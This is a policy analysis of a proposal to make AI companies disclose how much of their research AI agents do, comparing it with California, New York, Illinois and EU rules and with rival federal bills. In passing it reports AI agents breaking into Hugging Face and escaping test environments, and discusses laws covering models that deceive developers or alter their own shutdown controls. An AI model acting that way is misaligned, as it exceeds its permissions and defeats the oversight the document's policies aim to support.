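CAISI is the obvious place to look for such people, and ARI would have it advise the regulator. But ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November 8, describes a struggling office. The center, now named the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), has lost staff and gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. The government hired a director in April and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. Since then, the head of the center's parent institute has also served as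 the center's acting director. The center has also stopped publishing its research, and Congress began asking why in August.

The center's independence is also in doubt. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked its leaders to report informally to an office of the White House. Critics worry that the White House could soften or suppress findings to please the AI industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the center more attention and money. Both could be true, but the critics' worry matters more for confidential filings, because outside experts couldn't dispute the center's reading of a report they hadn't seen.

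CAISI's budget would hardly cover the examinations. If each examiner cost $300,000 a year in pay, benefits and equipment, a team of five at each of five companies would cost $7.5 million, or three-quarters of that budget. CAISI would also have to continue its other work, including testing models under agreements it signed in May with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By comparison, METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August. IFP recommends giving CAISI at least $84 million a year, roughly matching the British institute's budget, and wants it to be able to advise senior officials directly.

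ARI's blueprint calls for dedicated funding and special hiring powers for the examiners, and ARI's *Our Priorities* asks Congress to strengthen CAISI and establish it in law. Money could fix the staff shortage fairly quickly, since the government would need perhaps a few dozen specialists. Their pay would have to compete with AI companies' salaries, so ARI suggests using the hiring rules of a national laboratory. Establishing CAISI in law would make it harder for an administration to close the center, but the administration could still appoint a compliant director.

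The government's lack of authority is just as serious. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, two experts argued in a Common Dreams article that no federal agency had both the mandate and the expertise to investigate. As far as they knew, everyone who had examined the incident had OpenAI's consent. The examiners ARI proposes could look at a company's records without asking permission, which would be a large improvement even if there were only a few examiners.

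But they would still need agreed methods. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticized OpenAI's blueprint because it specified how federal law would override state rules in much more detail than how anyone would measure risks, set thresholds or assess companies. ARI is clearer about who would do the assessing, but also leaves the measurement rules for later.

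If Congress required the disclosures before it paid for examiners, companies would get used to filing reports that nobody checked. The early filings would still provide a baseline, but officials would have little idea how accurate it was. Congress could avoid this by funding even a small team of examiners before the first reports were due. The team could settle the definitions with the companies and inspect their records during the first quarter.

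## What do existing laws and agreements already require companies to disclose?

No rule in force in December 2026 makes a company report how much of its AI research it has handed over to AI. California requires regular reports on the dangers of internal deployment, and the European Union requires risk reports on models that reach its market. Laws like California's take effect in New York and Illinois in January. The US government relies on voluntary arrangements and has kept some of their terms secret. An official who read everything companies send under these rules would learn how each company assesses its own risks, but not the figures ARI wants.

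### California's reports on internal use

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies some duties to every frontier developer, meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. Most duties fall only on large frontier developers, which also had more than $500 million in revenue, counting affiliates, in the previous calendar year. A large developer must:

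- publish a safety framework and follow it, including its plans for managing catastrophic risk from internal use
- publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially changed frontier model
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the company chooses
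- report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury

SB 53's summary of internal-use risk is the closest equivalent in American law to ARI's quarterly disclosure. Companies normally submit it every quarter, it is confidential, and it concerns models that the public may never have seen. But it addresses catastrophic risk, which SB 53 defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The risk must also involve the model doing one of a few listed things, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control.

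Automating AI research isn't on that list. A company whose agents ran half of its research could honestly leave this out of its summary if it saw no material risk of an incident on the list. Anthropic's framework has a threshold for faster AI progress, so its assessments cover research automation and its summaries to the state may well mention it. What California learns therefore depends on which risks each company has decided to assess. The law doesn't prescribe a form, a method or any figures, so even if two companies covered the subject, their summaries might not be comparable.

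The transparency reports reveal even less about internal work. SB 53 defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party, so a company doesn't have to publish one for a model that only its own staff and agents use. A lab that has raised billions of dollars from investors but sells nothing could train a model above the compute threshold, keep it in-house and let it run most of the lab's research. Because the lab has no revenue, it wouldn't have to send summaries of internal-use risk either, and California would normally hear from it only after a critical safety incident. ARI's test is based on training costs instead of revenue, so it would cover this lab.

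SB 53 also defines critical safety incidents narrowly. Most of the definition requires that someone is killed or injured, or that a catastrophic risk materializes. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke such deception. Nobody was hurt when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so OpenAI's duty to report the break-in would have depended on whether the agents had deceived OpenAI itself.

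OpenAI opposed SB 53 before it passed but has since asked for a stronger law. According to Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI закликає Каліфорнію посилити законопроект про безпеку штучного інтелекту*, the company wants California to require monitoring of frontier models for possible serious incidents during training and evaluation. This would bring the law closer to where AI research automation happens, but a company could monitor its agents perfectly without telling the state how much research they do. Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a review of SB 53 for the Carnegie Endowment, defend the law as a way to gather evidence for later policy. They also want California to ensure that it receives enough information about serious incidents, and list recursive self-improvement among the problems California still has to address.

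The state can penalize a company that fails to send a summary, makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk or breaks its own framework. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company that the law counts as large. A company can change its framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. For example, it could raise a threshold for automated research that had become inconvenient.

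ARI objects to the state laws mainly because they let companies decide how much safety is enough. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* claims that each of the three leading developers has weakened or worked around its own safety commitments in the past two years, and that no outside standard prevented this. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) had already called "mere transparency" insufficient. That argument also applies to ARI's October proposal if Congress adopts it without the rest of the blueprint, because better figures would show officials that a company had automated most of its research but wouldn't give them a standard to hold it to.

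### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 will require companies to file in more states but to disclose little new information about research. Governor Kathy Hochul signed RAISE in December 2025, and after amendments it is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. Most of SB 315, which Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, takes effect on the same day. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that the Illinois law closely follows the definitions, thresholds and structure of both California's SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act. A company that qualifies as a large developer in California will therefore probably qualify in New York and Illinois too.

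New York's RAISE Act gives companies 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California's SB 53 gives them 15 days. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, notes that legislators removed mandatory outside evaluation from RAISE after fierce opposition. Legislators also added such a requirement to SB 53 and later removed it. Both laws now require companies to disclose the extent to which they used outside evaluators, but not to use them.

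From January 1, 2028, Illinois will require large developers to have an independent audit every year, which no other state does. The Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026) adds that developers must regularly send the state's emergency management agency summaries of the risks of using their models internally, and must report incidents within 72 hours. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* lists maximum penalties of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

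The audits could reveal more about research automation than any of the written summaries. The framework a company publishes in Illinois has to address risks from internal use, so an auditor checking whether the company follows it may need to see how its agents work and who approves their changes. But because the auditor's job is to judge compliance, the auditor would have no reason to measure automated research if the framework set no limit on it.

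### Europe's rules start with the market

The EU AI Act covers more models than the American laws. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of California's threshold. The European Commission can also designate smaller models. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks after a model meets the threshold or the developer knows that it will. The developer must then assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents.

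A code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how developers can comply with the Act. Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must show the Commission in some other way that they meet the Act's requirements. Signatories send the Commission's AI Office their safety frameworks, along with a report on each covered model before its release. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine contrasts this with SB 53, under which companies publish transparency reports on their websites, in *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025).

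The code comes closer to ARI's subject than SB 53 does. It lists the ability to automate AI research among the capabilities that developers should consider when they look for systemic risks. A report to the AI Office might therefore describe how well a model can do research, but it doesn't have to give the share of the company's research that the model already does. Two companies with equally capable models could submit similar test results, even if one used its model for a tenth of its research and the other for nearly all of it.

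The Act also has limited coverage of internal deployment, because its obligations apply mainly to models that a company places on the European market. Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, excludes a model that a company uses purely for internal processes, provided these aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. Companies and the Commission could disagree about whether building the next commercial model is "essential" to a product. If it isn't, a developer could use its best research model only internally, to help build weaker models, and submit reports only on those.

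The Commission has much stronger powers than California's Office of Emergency Services. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. If it suspected that automated research was creating a systemic risk in a model on the European market, it could ask for figures much like those in ARI's proposal. But it would have to know which figures to request, and American officials would have no right to see them.

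### The federal arrangements

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the most powerful AI systems to give the government their safety test results and other critical information, according to MeriTalk's *House Bill Looks to Make AI Models More Transparent*. In 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring such reports every quarter, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the department had finished the rule.

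Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before their release, as Conner explains, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. CBS News reported that the White House finalized the framework in August. Without the published terms, outsiders can't rule out that it requires companies to answer questions about their research. But access before release is designed to show what a finished model can do, and by then the company may have used the model in research for months.

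Companies may also feel less free to refuse than "voluntary" implies. About ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until July 1, and OpenAI later limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Conner calls the result a licensing system in practice. With that much leverage, officials could probably get figures on research automation just by asking. A company might answer once to get a model released, but the government would have no baseline for comparison, no common definitions and no legal penalty designed for misleading answers.

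CAISI's testing agreements come closest to regular technical contact between the government and the companies. The center has agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and CSIS says they are meant to assess models' capabilities and national security implications before public release. CAISI could learn from these tests that a new model is much better at research tasks than the last one, but not how many copies the developer runs, what those copies are allowed to do without approval or who checks their work.

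The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with Trump on September 29, 2026, is a voluntary agreement that covers how companies operate. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI, as Arnold & Porter explain in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026). Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

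The standards will determine whether the Accord helps with research automation. For example, a rule that people must approve certain changes to training code would give auditors a reason to look at what agents do to that code. The auditors are due a month before the standards, so companies will probably hire them before anyone knows exactly what they have to check. The government would learn very little from an audit that goes only to the company and its board.

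### What could an official learn about one company today?

| Rule | Who is covered | What the government receives | How often | Internal deployment | AI research automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Models above 10^26 operations; most duties need $500 million in revenue | Internal-use risk summaries and incident reports | Every three months or on the company's schedule; incidents within 15 days | Yes | Only if the company treats it as a catastrophic risk |
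| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same companies | Incident reports and other filings on the California template | Incidents within 72 hours | Probably much as in California | No specific duty |
| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | Much the same companies | Internal-use risk summaries and incident reports | Regularly; incidents within 72 hours; audits every year from 2028 | Yes | No specific duty |
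| EU AI Act and code of practice | Models presumed or designated to pose systemic risk | Risk reports on models, and incident reports | Before release, with later updates | Limited | The model's ability, not the company's use of it |
| June 2026 order | Companies that take part | Access to models | Before release | Unknown | Unknown |
| CAISI agreements | Five developers | Access to models for testing | Before release | Little | The model's ability at most |
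| White House Accord | Six companies that agreed to the December deadline | Not yet clear | Auditors due by the end of 2026 | Depends on the standards | Depends on the standards |
| ARI's August blueprint (proposed) | Models of at least 10^26 FLOP and $100 million in training costs | Figures on automation and human review | Every quarter, and within four business days of a material shift | Yes | Yes |

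Suppose that over two quarters, the share of a company's research compute used by its agents rises from 10% to 40%, while the share of the agents' output that people check falls from 5% to 1%. If no incident occurs and the company releases no new model, CAISI would have nothing new to test and the Commission would have no new report to read. California's Office of Emergency Services would probably receive two summaries of internal-use risk. If the company thought its automated monitors had made up for the loss of human review, it might say in both summaries that the risk remained low.

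That conclusion could be correct, but the office would have little basis for checking it. SB 53 doesn't require the company to include either figure or give the office a right to inspect its logs. A worried employee could disclose some of this information. The law protects staff responsible for managing safety risks if they reasonably believe that their company poses a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. An employee who had only noticed that people were checking less of the agents' work might not be confident that they qualified.

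The summaries of internal-use risk may also never reach the federal government. SB 53 lets the office and the state's attorney general send it incident and whistleblower reports, but that provision doesn't mention the summaries. California's annual public report, which starts in 2027, will cover incidents but not the summaries. The state documents most relevant to ARI's concern may therefore stay with a few people in Sacramento who have a specific need to see them.

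Under ARI's plan, a federal regulator would receive both figures and could send examiners to check them. California's summaries would still be useful because they explain how a company interprets its own risks. If a company told California that its oversight was strong but told the federal regulator that people now checked only a fifth as much of the agents' work as before, officials who saw both documents would know to ask about the discrepancy.

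### Would companies have to report the same thing twice?

A company that already files reports in California, and will soon file them in New York and Illinois, may object to another set. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) gives that objection some support, because it concludes that the three states have created essentially a national framework without federal action.

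The objection that companies would be repeating state reports is weak against the quarterly disclosures. These would require additional work, but no state asks for review-sampling rates or the share of compute that goes to autonomous work. The objection is stronger against the rest of the August blueprint, which calls for published safety frameworks, incident reports and compliance checks.

Americans for Responsible Innovation answers it with the rule that a federal duty replaces a state one only if it covers the same conduct and is at least as protective. States could still go further than the federal minimum. The result would differ from one duty to another:

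- **Safety frameworks.** A federal framework with binding minimum standards would probably satisfy the states' publication rules, which leave the standards to the company.
- **Incident reports.** ARI asks for "prompt" reports without setting a deadline. If regulators chose five days, a federal report could replace California's 15-day report but not the 72-hour reports in New York and Illinois.
- **Internal-use risk summaries.** Figures on research automation don't cover the risk that a model might help someone build a weapon, so the quarterly disclosures alone wouldn't replace these summaries.
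- **Audits.** Federal examiners would check much of what Illinois wants auditors to check, but the two sides could easily disagree about whether a government examination protects people as well as an independent audit.

ARI doesn't say who would settle such disagreements. SB 53 has a procedure that Congress could borrow, although it applies only to incident reporting. California's Office of Emergency Services can designate a federal rule that is substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter. A company then declares that it will follow the federal rule, and breaking that rule counts as breaking state law. This would give companies a clear answer in advance, but each state would decide for itself, and state officials who disliked the federal regulator could delay the decision.

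Broad preemption, in which federal law overrides state law, would be easier for companies. A House draft from June would have overridden state AI laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). The Institute for Security and Technology warns that such plans might leave no working rule for a while, because Congress can cancel state laws in a day, but nobody has yet developed the metrics for recursive self-improvement or trained enough certified assessors. ARI's approach largely avoids this gap because a state duty would continue until a federal one matched it.

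If a federal report replaced a state one, the state might stop receiving a copy, and SB 53 explicitly allows this for incident reports. California's emergency officials could then learn about a dangerous incident at a company in San Francisco only if the federal government chose to tell them. Congress could prevent this by requiring the federal regulator to forward such reports to any state whose requirement they replaced.

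## How does the proposal compare with its rivals, and could any of them become law?

By August 2026, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had each published a blueprint for federal AI law and Congress was considering many measures of its own, as the blueprint from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) noted. Only some of these plans deal directly with AI research automation. The mildest would let officials ask companies for figures, and the strictest would ban self-improving models. ARI's proposal is nearer the mild end because it would require companies to report what they do without making them stop.

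### Proposals to monitor research automation

The closest rival is the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, a House bill from George Whitesides, a California Democrat, and Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican. They introduced it, probably in August, in response to the July letter from AI company employees. According to *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, from Whitesides' office, CAISI would track how well AI systems can research and develop later models, and federal testers would measure this ability directly before a model's release. Testers could also request a company's internal figures on AI-driven development, including its estimate of how much work AI completed without human review and how it made that estimate.

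That estimate measures nearly the same thing as ARI's review-sampling rate, since if people examine 2% of what the agents produce, 98% goes unreviewed. But ARI would have companies file every quarter, while Whitesides would rely on officials to request the information through voluntary testing agreements. CAISI has such agreements with five developers, not including Meta. Officials also have to know when to ask. If a company automated half of its research in May and the next request came in November, the government would learn about the change six months late.

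Whitesides's bill has an advantage over a disclosure program alone because it includes testing. A company can relabel autonomous work as supervised, but that wouldn't change its model's test scores. If a model scored very well on research tasks while its developer reported hardly any automation, officials would have a reason to look closer. ARI's August blueprint would get the same check from federal testing teams, but Congress might adopt the disclosures without the teams.

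The Institute for Progress (IFP) takes a broader approach. Fist and colleagues chose 23 measures that they consider worthwhile even if research automation turns out less dangerous than people fear. These include tighter controls on AI chips, better defenses against cyberattacks and engineered diseases, and more electricity for data centers. On disclosure, they want AI companies and industry bodies to publish information about trends and risks in research automation. They want Congress to require transparency about how companies manage those risks, along with incident reports, whistleblower protections and documents describing how models should behave.

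IFP would legally require companies to explain how they manage risk, but would let them choose whether to publish much of their data on automation. ARI would require companies to report that data and would keep most of it confidential. Outside researchers would learn more under IFP's version if companies cooperated fully, but a company with worrying figures would have the most reason to withhold them.

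OpenAI published its blueprint on June 2, 2026, the same week its chief executive, Sam Altman, met congressional leaders, according to the Institute for Security and Technology. OpenAI's plan would override state rules and is vague about methods of measurement. ARI's proposal is more specific about what companies would report and how often, and it would keep a state rule in force until a federal one matched it.

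### Preparing to slow down

The July letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asked for more than monitoring. Its signatories, who included chief executives, co-founders and chief scientists, wanted the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They wanted governments to be able to slow development later, but didn't call for an immediate slowdown.

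Competition helps explain why people at AI companies would ask the government for this. Suppose two companies would both rather slow down together than race, but each would rather race than be the only one to slow down. If neither can check what the other is doing, both will probably race. An outside body that could verify a slowdown would let each company slow down on the condition that the other does too.

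Fist and colleagues point out that the letter didn't give specific evidence for its claims and that "pacing" could mean many different policies. They suggest an if-then version, in which the government would decide which kinds of automated research could pose severe risks and set a threshold for each. If a company crossed one, the government would encourage it to move people and compute to spreading existing AI capabilities more widely or making research automation safer.

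For example, a company might cross a threshold when AI ran 90% of some risky type of research without human direction. It could then move chips from that research to serving customers and improving its monitoring of agents. Fist and colleagues want pacing to prevent only the most dangerous jumps, so models might still get better much faster than they do today.

Someone has to measure whether a company has crossed such a threshold, and ARI's filings could help with that in the US. They would be less useful for an agreement with China, because Chinese officials would have little reason to trust confidential reports held in Washington. IFP therefore recommends developing technology to verify how data centers use their chips, and building a data center where outsiders could verify everything. It also wants the US and China to work on joint guidelines for managing rapid gains in AI capabilities.

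Altman, Anthropic co-founders Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, and DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis have publicly suggested that they would support managing the pace of AI development. That makes pacing more politically realistic, but supporting the option is much easier than accepting a particular limit on one's own company.

### Limits and bans

Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, wants limits in place before companies automate AI development further. According to a summary he gave CNBC in September, his planned Human Control Over AI Act would ban recursively self-improving models and models that alter their own main goals or the systems for containing them and shutting them down (Stan, 2026, *'Civilizational extinction risk'*). The ban would last until federal safeguards existed and a new agency approved the activity.

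The agency would focus on OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. It would license the training and deployment of models, and independent auditors inside each company would report directly to the agency. Employees who disabled safeguards or logging could face criminal penalties, and companies would need extensive liability insurance before releasing a model. Khanna said he had drawn on talks with AI safety nonprofits, including METR, rather than on requests from AI executives.

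The bill's effect would depend largely on how it defined recursive self-improvement. A broad definition could halt much of the research at every leading company, while Anthropic's narrower one, which requires full autonomy, might stop nothing today. A company could also avoid meeting the narrower definition by having a person approve each step without understanding it. An agency enforcing either definition would need figures much like those ARI wants companies to disclose, although Khanna's auditors could collect them inside the companies.

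The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, wants governments to press companies to limit recursive self-improvement immediately. In *We must pressure AI companies*, Brakel (2026) called proposals from the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI for on-site inspectors "excellent first steps", but not enough. He wants limits to last until researchers work out how to make self-improvement safe, and he opposes any deal that would shield the companies from liability. His statement is a demand to governments rather than a bill, so it doesn't say who would decide when the research was good enough.

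Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a bill that would go further. It would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence, Barrett (2026) reports in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*. Unlike Khanna's ban, which could end once safeguards were in place, this one would remain even if researchers thought they had solved the safety problems. But the bill targets a level of capability, so a company might automate a great deal of research before reaching it.

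### Is disclosure a first step or a substitute for action?

The main argument for starting with disclosure is that every stronger policy depends on the information. A regulator can't enforce a limit on automated research without knowing how much of it a company does. If officials guessed and set the limit at 50%, and every leading company turned out to be at 70%, they would have to stop work across the industry or give up the limit. A year of filings could help them choose a better one. Disclosure would also remain useful if research automation stalled, whereas a ban could have needlessly delayed medical or scientific advances.

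Opponents of a disclosure-only policy can reply that Congress already knows enough to act. AI agents have broken out of test environments, and company leaders warn about automated research. A disclosure law could let politicians take credit for regulating AI without banning any dangerous practice. Americans for Responsible Innovation made clear in a September letter to the Senate, which FLI also signed, that it doesn't see disclosure as enough either.

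Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026) summarizes the journalist Casey Newton's argument that Congress passed no meaningful regulation of social media despite years of debate after the 2016 election, leaving judges and juries to do most of the regulating. Congress could likewise collect years of reports on AI and never agree on what to do about them. But it didn't pass an effective disclosure law for social media either, so the comparison doesn't prove that disclosure weakens later rules.

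Timing is the bigger problem. Suppose Congress passed ARI's disclosure requirements at the end of March 2027 and regulators finished the definitions in 180 days. The first full quarter under the rules would run from October to December. If companies had 40 days to file, the first reports would arrive in February 2028 and the second in May, when officials could first compare two quarters. Fist and colleagues note that Altman wants OpenAI to have a "true automated researcher" by March 2028. The government might therefore see its first trend only after the arrival of such a system, the event it most wanted to anticipate.

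A law should therefore settle in advance what happens when the figures cross certain thresholds. ARI's August blueprint partly does this by making companies commit to responses in their safety frameworks. If the October proposal stood alone, officials might have to start a new political fight each time a filing alarmed them. A ban wouldn't automatically be better, because Congress would also need time to pass it and an agency to enforce it. Disclosure is a sensible first step, but only if Congress writes at least some of the next steps into the same law.

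ARI is willing to support transparency bills that fall short of its full plan. According to Bloomberg Government, it backs the House's AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, and its vice president of communications, Chris MacKenzie, argued that transparency encourages companies to compete on safety. ARI can hold that position and also want binding rules, but a senator could cite its support for smaller bills as a reason to pass only those.

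### Would reporting put American companies behind China?

The direct cost of reporting would be small for the leading companies. Suppose a company needed 20 people, at $400,000 each a year, to collect and check the figures. That would cost $8 million a year, which is 0.08% of a $10 billion training budget, though 8% of a $100 million one. ARI's filings also wouldn't delay a training run or a release, unlike the licenses in Khanna's plan.

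The larger worry is that US officials might see a sharp rise in automation at an American company and restrict it without knowing whether its Chinese rivals were close behind. Chinese companies wouldn't have to send these reports to Washington, so officials would know much more about automation at home than in China. IFP wants intelligence agencies to improve their analysis of foreign AI development, which would help fill this gap. It also says that policies shouldn't systematically disadvantage more cautious companies and countries.

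Better information about American companies could also support the US position. Officials would have more reason to think the country had time for additional safety checks if the filings showed that automation was giving US developers a growing lead, and less reason to fear that a rival could take the lead by automating faster if the filings showed little effect. Keeping officials uninformed about American companies wouldn't make those companies more competitive, though either finding would be more useful with good evidence on China.

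Supporters of stricter rules also take China seriously. Khanna, the top Democrat on the House Select Committee on China, calls in his plan for the administration to pursue enforceable agreements and targeted export controls. Brakel wants governments to invest in hardware verification that could support a deal that includes the United States and China. Competition with China is therefore a strong argument against limits that only American companies would have to obey, but a weak one against confidential reports that don't restrict their research.

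### What have people said about ARI's plan?

No company, government official or outside critic appears to have responded publicly to ARI's October proposal specifically. By early December it had been out for less than six weeks, and the midterm elections took up part of that time, so the lack of responses is weak evidence of how much support the proposal has.

Anthropic already publishes figures on research automation, so a mandatory quarterly disclosure might burden its less open competitors more. OpenAI has asked California for stronger monitoring, so it would find it awkward to oppose federal monitoring in principle. Judging by their own plans, both companies would probably argue more over who sees the data, how regulators define autonomous work and whether the states can add their own rules than over monitoring itself.

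### Which bills could carry the disclosures?

The most developed legislation in the House began as the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released on June 4, 2026. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* lists reporting duties for frontier developers, mandatory outside audits and whistleblower protections among the draft's provisions. The nearly 300-page draft would also have overridden state laws on model development, which prompted the protest letter from state lawmakers that ARI helped organize.

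The sponsors answered with a narrower bill in July. The Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* explains that it gives legislative text to one part of the earlier draft. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) divides companies that have trained or started training a model above 10^26 operations into three levels:

- **All frontier developers** would publish a report on each new or substantially changed model they deploy, and would report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.
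- **Large developers**, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years, would also publish and follow a safety framework and hire an outside auditor every year to check their compliance.
- **Very large developers**, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending over the same period, would also hire a licensed organization to judge whether their safety practices were adequate. It would report at least every six months.

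Under the bill's closest provision to ARI's quarterly disclosure, large developers would send the Commerce Department a confidential summary of catastrophic risks from internal use, normally every three months. A new Under Secretary for AI Security would have to review each summary, and state attorneys general could opt in to receive copies. But the bill's reporting section doesn't require developers to report how much research AI does or how much of that work people check. As under California's law, a company could leave both figures out if it didn't think they affected catastrophic risk.

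The licensed organizations would get closer to the information ARI wants. They would have access to unredacted records and would assess risks from internal use as well as released models. One of them might find that agents were changing training code without approval and report this to the Under Secretary. But another might focus on biological weapons and say little about research automation, so the government still couldn't count on comparable figures from every company.

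ARI's disclosures would fit into this bill without a new reporting system. Congress could add compute shares, review rates and material-change disclosures to the confidential reports the bill already requires. The Under Secretary might instead try to add them by regulation, since the bill allows rules on the approach and format of reports. A clear amendment would be safer, because a company could object that a demand for entirely new figures goes beyond format, and a court might agree.

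Congress would also need to change who has to file. A company that spent $200 million a year on training and $300 million on AI development overall would meet ARI's conditions if its model was large enough. But it would spend only $900 million on development over three years, short of the FRONTIER Act's $1 billion condition. A well-funded lab with no revenue would not be covered either, however much it spent. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, criticizes a similar gap in the definition of very large developers. He also wants regulators to be able to lower the compute threshold, because the bill only lets them raise it.

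King calls the FRONTIER Act the most promising bill so far for governing frontier AI, largely because it leaves technical judgments to specialists who can update their methods. He also reports that Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI thought the earlier draft would do more harm than good but considers the new bill by far the best AI safety bill introduced so far.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) is less enthusiastic. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, ARI president Brad Carson welcomed the changes but objected that the bill would override state safeguards immediately, while the new market for independent assessors would take years to develop. The bill's deadlines support his objection. If it became law in March 2027, Commerce would have until September to write the licensing rules. If the first capable assessor got its license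 six months later, very large developers could wait until March 2029 to hire one.

ARI also objects that the bill would let companies make the initial decision about releasing dangerous models by weighing benefits against risks, and that it gives whistleblowers no way to report violations. Adding ARI's disclosures wouldn't fix either problem. It could also make it harder for ARI to decide whether to support the bill, because the group might get the data it wants in a bill whose treatment of state law it opposes.

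*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported on September 14 that Senate negotiators wanted two other approaches. They would give AI companies a duty of care, meaning a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm, and let the government block unsafe models. Federal law would also override state AI laws. Regular disclosures could help officials decide when to block a model. A company under a duty of care might also avoid measuring its automation for fear that the results would prove it had been careless, and a duty to report would remove that option.

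Ten days later, Democratic senators Chris Coons and Brian Schatz and Republican senators Katie Britt and James Lankford announced a bill devoted to disclosure. The bill would have the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforce new requirements for certain AI companies, according to *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (Gold, 2026). The FTC polices unfair and deceptive business practices, so it has experience with false statements, but it would need different expertise to judge whether a company had counted its agents' compute correctly.

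| Proposal | Closest provision to ARI's filings | What ARI's filings would add |
|---|---|---|
| Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act | Officials can request figures on AI-driven development and unreviewed work | A fixed schedule and a duty to report |
| IFP's recommendations | Companies publish information on trends in research automation | A legal duty to provide the figures |
| FRONTIER Act | Summaries of internal-use risk, normally every three months | Figures on automation and human review, and reports of sudden shifts |
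| AI Foundation Model Transparency Act | The FTC sets disclosure rules for the largest models | Facts about how the whole company does research |
| Senate negotiators' draft | Power to block unsafe models | Regular evidence to help decide when to use it |
| Human Control Over AI Act (planned) | Auditors inside each company | Comparable figures every quarter |

### Could the White House act first?

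Jay Clayton's federal task force, which DiMolfetta links to the October proposal, could adopt some of ARI's ideas without waiting for Congress. The task force appears to be the same body that set the White House Accord's deadlines for outside auditors and for minimum standards on internal controls.

Those standards offer the fastest route. The task force could tell companies to measure the share of compute their agents use and the share of the agents' work that people check, and have the auditors verify both. This would create a baseline within months. But the Accord is voluntary, and a future administration could abandon it, so it would lack the legal force ARI wants. The task force would also have to arrange for the government to receive the results.

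Clayton chaired the SEC from 2017 to 2020, so he knows the system that ARI adapted. His record suggests that he might prefer flexible guidance to detailed forms. In 2018 his SEC issued guidance on how existing disclosure rules applied to cyber risks. The SEC adopted the four-day reporting rule for cyber incidents only in 2023, under his successor. He might therefore accept ARI's idea that companies should report material changes but resist a long list of required figures. That would be a poor compromise, because the vagueness of "material" is one of the plan's main weaknesses.

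### What could pass in the next Congress?

None of the House bills moved quickly in 2026. In mid-September, Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that none of the 11 bills that had cleared committee had reached the House floor. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page listed that bill as pending in the Energy and Commerce Committee, with the Science, Space, and Technology Committee also due to consider it. Any bill that hasn't become law when the current Congress ends in early January will expire, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

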